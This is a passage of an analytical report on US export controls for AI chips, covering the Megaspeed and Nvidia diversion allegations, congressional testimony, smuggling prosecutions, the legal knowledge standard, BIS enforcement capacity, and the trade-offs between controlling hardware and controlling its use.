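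The Apex contracts also show how hard it can be to apply a rule based on where the buyer is headquartered. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records an order for 440 systems at $1.52 billion. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems in the two entries were similar, the deposit covered about the full cost of the hardware. If Megaspeed merely held title to machines that Alibaba had paid for, prosecutors could argue that Alibaba was the real buyer and that the sale needed a license. A defense lawyer would answer that a deposit is not a purchase, and that a tenant who reserves all of a building's capacity often pays in advance. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

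The strongest public evidence of restricted chips at a site linked to Alice Huang came from loan filings. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation, describes filings in which a Shanghai company pledged 193 servers as collateral in January 2025. The company is a subsidiary of a business that Huang founded in 2015. She sold her shares in that business in 2017, and nobody has established that she was involved in buying the servers.

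The collateral included 52 Super Micro servers with H100s and H200s, and 22 Dell servers with H800s. Nvidia could not lawfully sell H100s or H200s to a Chinese data center without a license at any time before the filing, so their presence is suspicious in itself. An investigator would also need the sales records to tell whether the H800s were sold illegally, because selling them to China was legal until the autumn of 2023.

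### What Nvidia, officials and Congress say

Nvidia's defense is that it didn't know. In his written testimony to the Senate, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his belief, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia has nonetheless delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations.

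It isn't clear how thoroughly Nvidia checked Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, says Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. Huang told the committee that these checks were the job of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.

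In his interview the next day, Teter testified that he directed the block on Megaspeed in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). But the Justice and Commerce departments and Nvidia's spokesperson all said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Four months is a long time for a customer placing orders of this size, and the published summary doesn't explain the difference. There may have been two steps, a first listing and then a wider order.

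BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Nvidia about the H20, saying that it needs a license for a particular customer. After that, the company can't claim it didn't know. Nvidia says it never got such a letter about Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025, and that Representative Gregory Meeks wants to know why the administration didn't share its concerns with Nvidia. One possible reason it didn't is that a letter to the seller can alert the suspect, which investigators try to avoid while still collecting evidence.

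Congress is also examining whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report to that effect. Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, testified that he contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who sent him to the enforcement staff. He said they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. The joint statement describes an orderly handover to the Justice Department. These accounts agree that Teter made contact, but they do not agree on whether this affected the investigation.

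A third dispute is about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite media reports that Lutnick kept the government from adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. They have asked his family's investment firm, which held a large stake in Nvidia, for information. The joint statement instead credits the investigation to the Commerce Department's "excellent work" under him. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why "our government let him do that".

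### What the prosecutions turned on

The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025. It also claims that export penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no totals. The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's $300 million fine against the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, since eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The department may be comparing something other than total fines.

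Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show what prosecutors rely on.

In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Over about seven months, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors could base the case on the shipments and false statements without knowing what anyone in China had computed. They announced the plea on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The change was no defense, because Hsu had no license when the chips left.

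In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay about $140 million. It had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List, through a customer with a different name. Many other Chinese buyers could have bought the same tools lawfully, so the case depended on who the customer was and whether Cadence's staff knew. Internal messages showed that they did, including one in which a manager told colleagues to avoid writing the university's name in English because the subject was too sensitive.

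**Super Micro servers.** Prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 and added Shao in December. One of the original three, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a company co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. The other two defendants are fugitives. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. They are based on shipments, deceptive orders and messages in which, AsiaOne reports, Shao acknowledged that Megaspeed was the real purchaser behind other companies' names. Prosecutors also alleged in March that the group had set out dummy servers for inspectors to see. They have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

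Prosecutors were lucky that in each case somebody wrote down what they were doing, and they can't count on that in future cases. None of these cases depended on measuring a chip or adding up anyone's computing. BIS has not had time to build a case under the November 2026 rule on data centers. The hardest thing to prove under that rule will be what a supplier knew about its customer's customers.

### How the knowledge standard works

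Whether a supplier's knowledge matters depends on the kind of rule and the kind of penalty. If a company sends a controlled chip directly to China without a license, BIS can fine it even if it misread the datasheet. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Prosecutors can seek a prison sentence of up to 20 years, but they have to prove that the person broke the law willfully. Under an end-use rule, knowledge is part of the offense, so a supplier who really didn't know hasn't broken the rule and can't be fined.

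BIS tells exporters in its general guidance to watch for "red flags", signs that a deal is not what it seems. For example, a customer may refuse to say what the product is for, turn down installation that buyers normally want, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added warning signs for AI chips, such as a data center that can't show it has enough electricity to run them. A seller who sees a red flag has to ask questions and, if the answers don't resolve the concern, should hold the shipment or apply for a license.

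If there is no red flag, the general guidance lets an exporter rely on what the customer tells it. This is sensible for most trade, since a company selling laboratory pumps can't investigate every customer. For AI chips, it gives sellers a bad incentive not to ask questions, because the answers can only hurt a seller who would otherwise be free to ship.

Suppose a server maker expects to earn $5 million on a $50 million order and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the buyer will rent the servers to a company in China. If it asks and always gets an honest answer, it loses the sale one time in five, for an average cost of $1 million. If it doesn't ask, it risks a fine of up to $100 million, but only if the buyer does have a Chinese tenant and BIS can prove that the seller knew or deliberately avoided finding out. If *p* is the chance that BIS proves this, the expected fine is:

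0.2 × *p* × $100 million = *p* × $20 million

Not asking is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is below 5 percent. A seller with a 50 percent profit margin would lose $5 million on average by asking, so the break-even value of *p* for that seller is 25 percent. This calculation leaves out prison, bad publicity and the loss of future supplies, which matter a great deal to a large company but less to a new trading firm.

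The prohibition on willful avoidance is meant to stop sellers from choosing not to learn who uses their chips, but proving a violation usually requires a document showing that someone decided not to find out. A seller who never thought about a cloud company's tenants leaves no such document. When Senator Andy Kim asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about companies that rent out its chips, Huang said "They're not my customers" and that knowing the end users was a real problem. Nvidia can't see those users directly, but unlike most suppliers, it can refuse to supply a cloud company that won't identify its tenants.

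BIS can correct the incentive by requiring sellers to question their customers. The due-diligence duty in the November 2026 rule moves in this direction. If the duty is clear enough, an investigator can treat the lack of a customer check in the seller's files as a breach, without having to prove what anyone was thinking. Companies may respond by collecting forms that nobody reads, but a false answer on a form is still useful evidence against the customer who gave it.

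### BIS's resources

BIS is small for this work. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. In 2025 it had between 500 and 600 employees, who also handle licenses and investigations for everything else on the Commerce Control List. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and the Center for a New American Security found that year that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The contracts in Megaspeed's records alone add up to more than 50 times BIS's annual budget.

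Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing perhaps 1.6 million AI chips this year. If these all went to data centers with 10,000 chips each, there would be 160 sites. One officer inspecting two sites a week would need about a year and a half to visit them all.

One visit is more or less enough to check that the chips arrived. In a California case from August 2025, prosecutors described an order worth about $28 million for which the officer in Singapore could not confirm delivery or find the buyer at its stated address. But an inspector can learn almost nothing about use from one visit, because the tenant can change the following week. To enforce an end-use rule by inspection, BIS would have to keep returning to the same 160 sites or station people there. A larger budget therefore helps BIS enforce hardware rules more than rules on use, unless it spends the money on analysts who read companies'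 records.

Inspections can fail even when the target is hardware. BIS agents visited Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, but more than a year later the US government still had not blacklisted the company. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. The Malaysian and Singaporean governments can search buildings and seize servers in their own territory, which American officers can't do, so their help is probably worth more to BIS than a few more officers of its own.

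### Enforcement by companies and banks

Companies can act faster than BIS because they don't need proof. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before officials say Nvidia did. Dell also stopped selling to Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, that February over concerns about smuggling. Aperia had bought the 22 Dell servers later pledged in Shanghai. It denies any wrongdoing.

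A supplier's block on a customer is weak if other suppliers don't know about it. Nvidia sells mostly through server makers, and Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia may not have informed them when it blocked companies associated with Alice Huang's network. If it didn't, those companies could have kept buying servers that contained Nvidia's chips. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Chips do go missing from inventories for ordinary reasons, but 50 is also about the number a smuggler would order.

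Nvidia limits how much its cloud partners abroad may rent to Chinese customers, and unlike the government's threshold, this limit grows with the partner's size. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that partners had to keep 51 percent for non-Chinese customers. At that level, Nvidia's limit is stricter than the government's only for partners with fewer than about 680 B200s. It may still have been useful before November, when the law set no general limit, and it gave Nvidia a reason to ask partners who their tenants were.

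Some purchases involve more than one company that a supplier would want to check. Megaspeed bought equipment from Aivres, a server maker in California with ownership ties to Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. A sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside California is not an export, so an ordinary export rule would apply only when the servers leave the country, but Nvidia can refuse the sale earlier under its own policy.

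Banks have a financial reason to care whether servers comply with export controls, because they often lend against them, and a server that its owner can't lawfully rent out or resell is poor collateral. That probably explains the paused loans in Southeast Asia that Nanos and colleagues mention. A lender can also ask for information that BIS can't easily get, such as serial numbers, proof of location and a list of tenants. The Shanghai filings show how revealing those records can be. But the lender there apparently accepted restricted chips as security, and a Chinese bank has no duty to enforce American law.

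Private enforcement has faults. A cautious supplier may cut off a whole country, as Nvidia reportedly did in Southeast Asia, and an honest data center operator there has nobody to appeal to. A supplier that makes most of its money from the sales it is meant to police will sometimes give a good customer the benefit of the doubt. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said that he had only recently seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly, a remarkable admission given that the first chip rule came out in October 2022.

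### The case for controlling hardware

Hardware rules are attractive because few companies have to follow them at the start of the supply chain. Nvidia and a few other companies design most advanced AI chips outside China, and TSMC makes nearly all of those. The hardware is also bulky. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs more than a metric ton, and a large cluster needs hundreds of racks. Officials can refuse a license before anything ships, when a mistaken refusal delays the buyer but does the government no harm. They don't have to decide what a model is for or read a customer's messages.

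The small number of chipmakers makes only the first sale easier to control. By the time a server reaches a data center, it may have passed through four or five companies, some of them a few months old. Servers with eight chips are also much easier to hide than full racks, and smugglers have shipped them under false labels. Controls on shipments to China also didn't cover chips rented abroad, which probably supplied more capacity than smuggling did.

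These objections show that some chips get past hardware rules, but the rules can still work. Smuggling raises prices, limits the size of orders and leaves the buyer without a warranty or spare parts. This is a serious handicap for a developer that needs 30,000 matching chips in one building, but only a nuisance for a university that wants 50.

### The case for controlling use

The argument for rules on use is that they target harmful uses more directly than rules on hardware do. A hardware threshold treats a hospital and a weapons laboratory alike if they buy the same chip. Under rules on use, officials can adjust one customer's license without redefining controlled chips for everyone. They can also reverse a decision by having a data center cut off a tenant, which is not possible once a chip has been exported.

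Each of these advantages depends on information the regulated companies hold. Officials have to know who the tenant is and what it is doing before they can adjust or reverse anything. Companies can also lobby over flexible conditions more easily than over a numerical limit. Teter testified that in early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter said he passed them to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which edited them, and that he then presented their position on a call with American officials. Rulemaking normally involves asking buyers whether a condition is workable, but this is less common when the conditions exist because the government doesn't trust the buyers.

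Rules on use also tend to place the greatest burden on companies that are honest about their customers. A Malaysian operator that discloses one Chinese tenant has to apply for a license, while an operator that conceals ten can avoid applying until it is caught.

In practice, BIS has the most power over how an operator uses its hardware when it also controls the next delivery, which is why it threatens the operator's future supply in both the May 2025 guidance and the November 2026 rule. That threat does little to deter a front company that plans to place one large order and disappear, so enforcement against such a company depends on the check before the servers ship.
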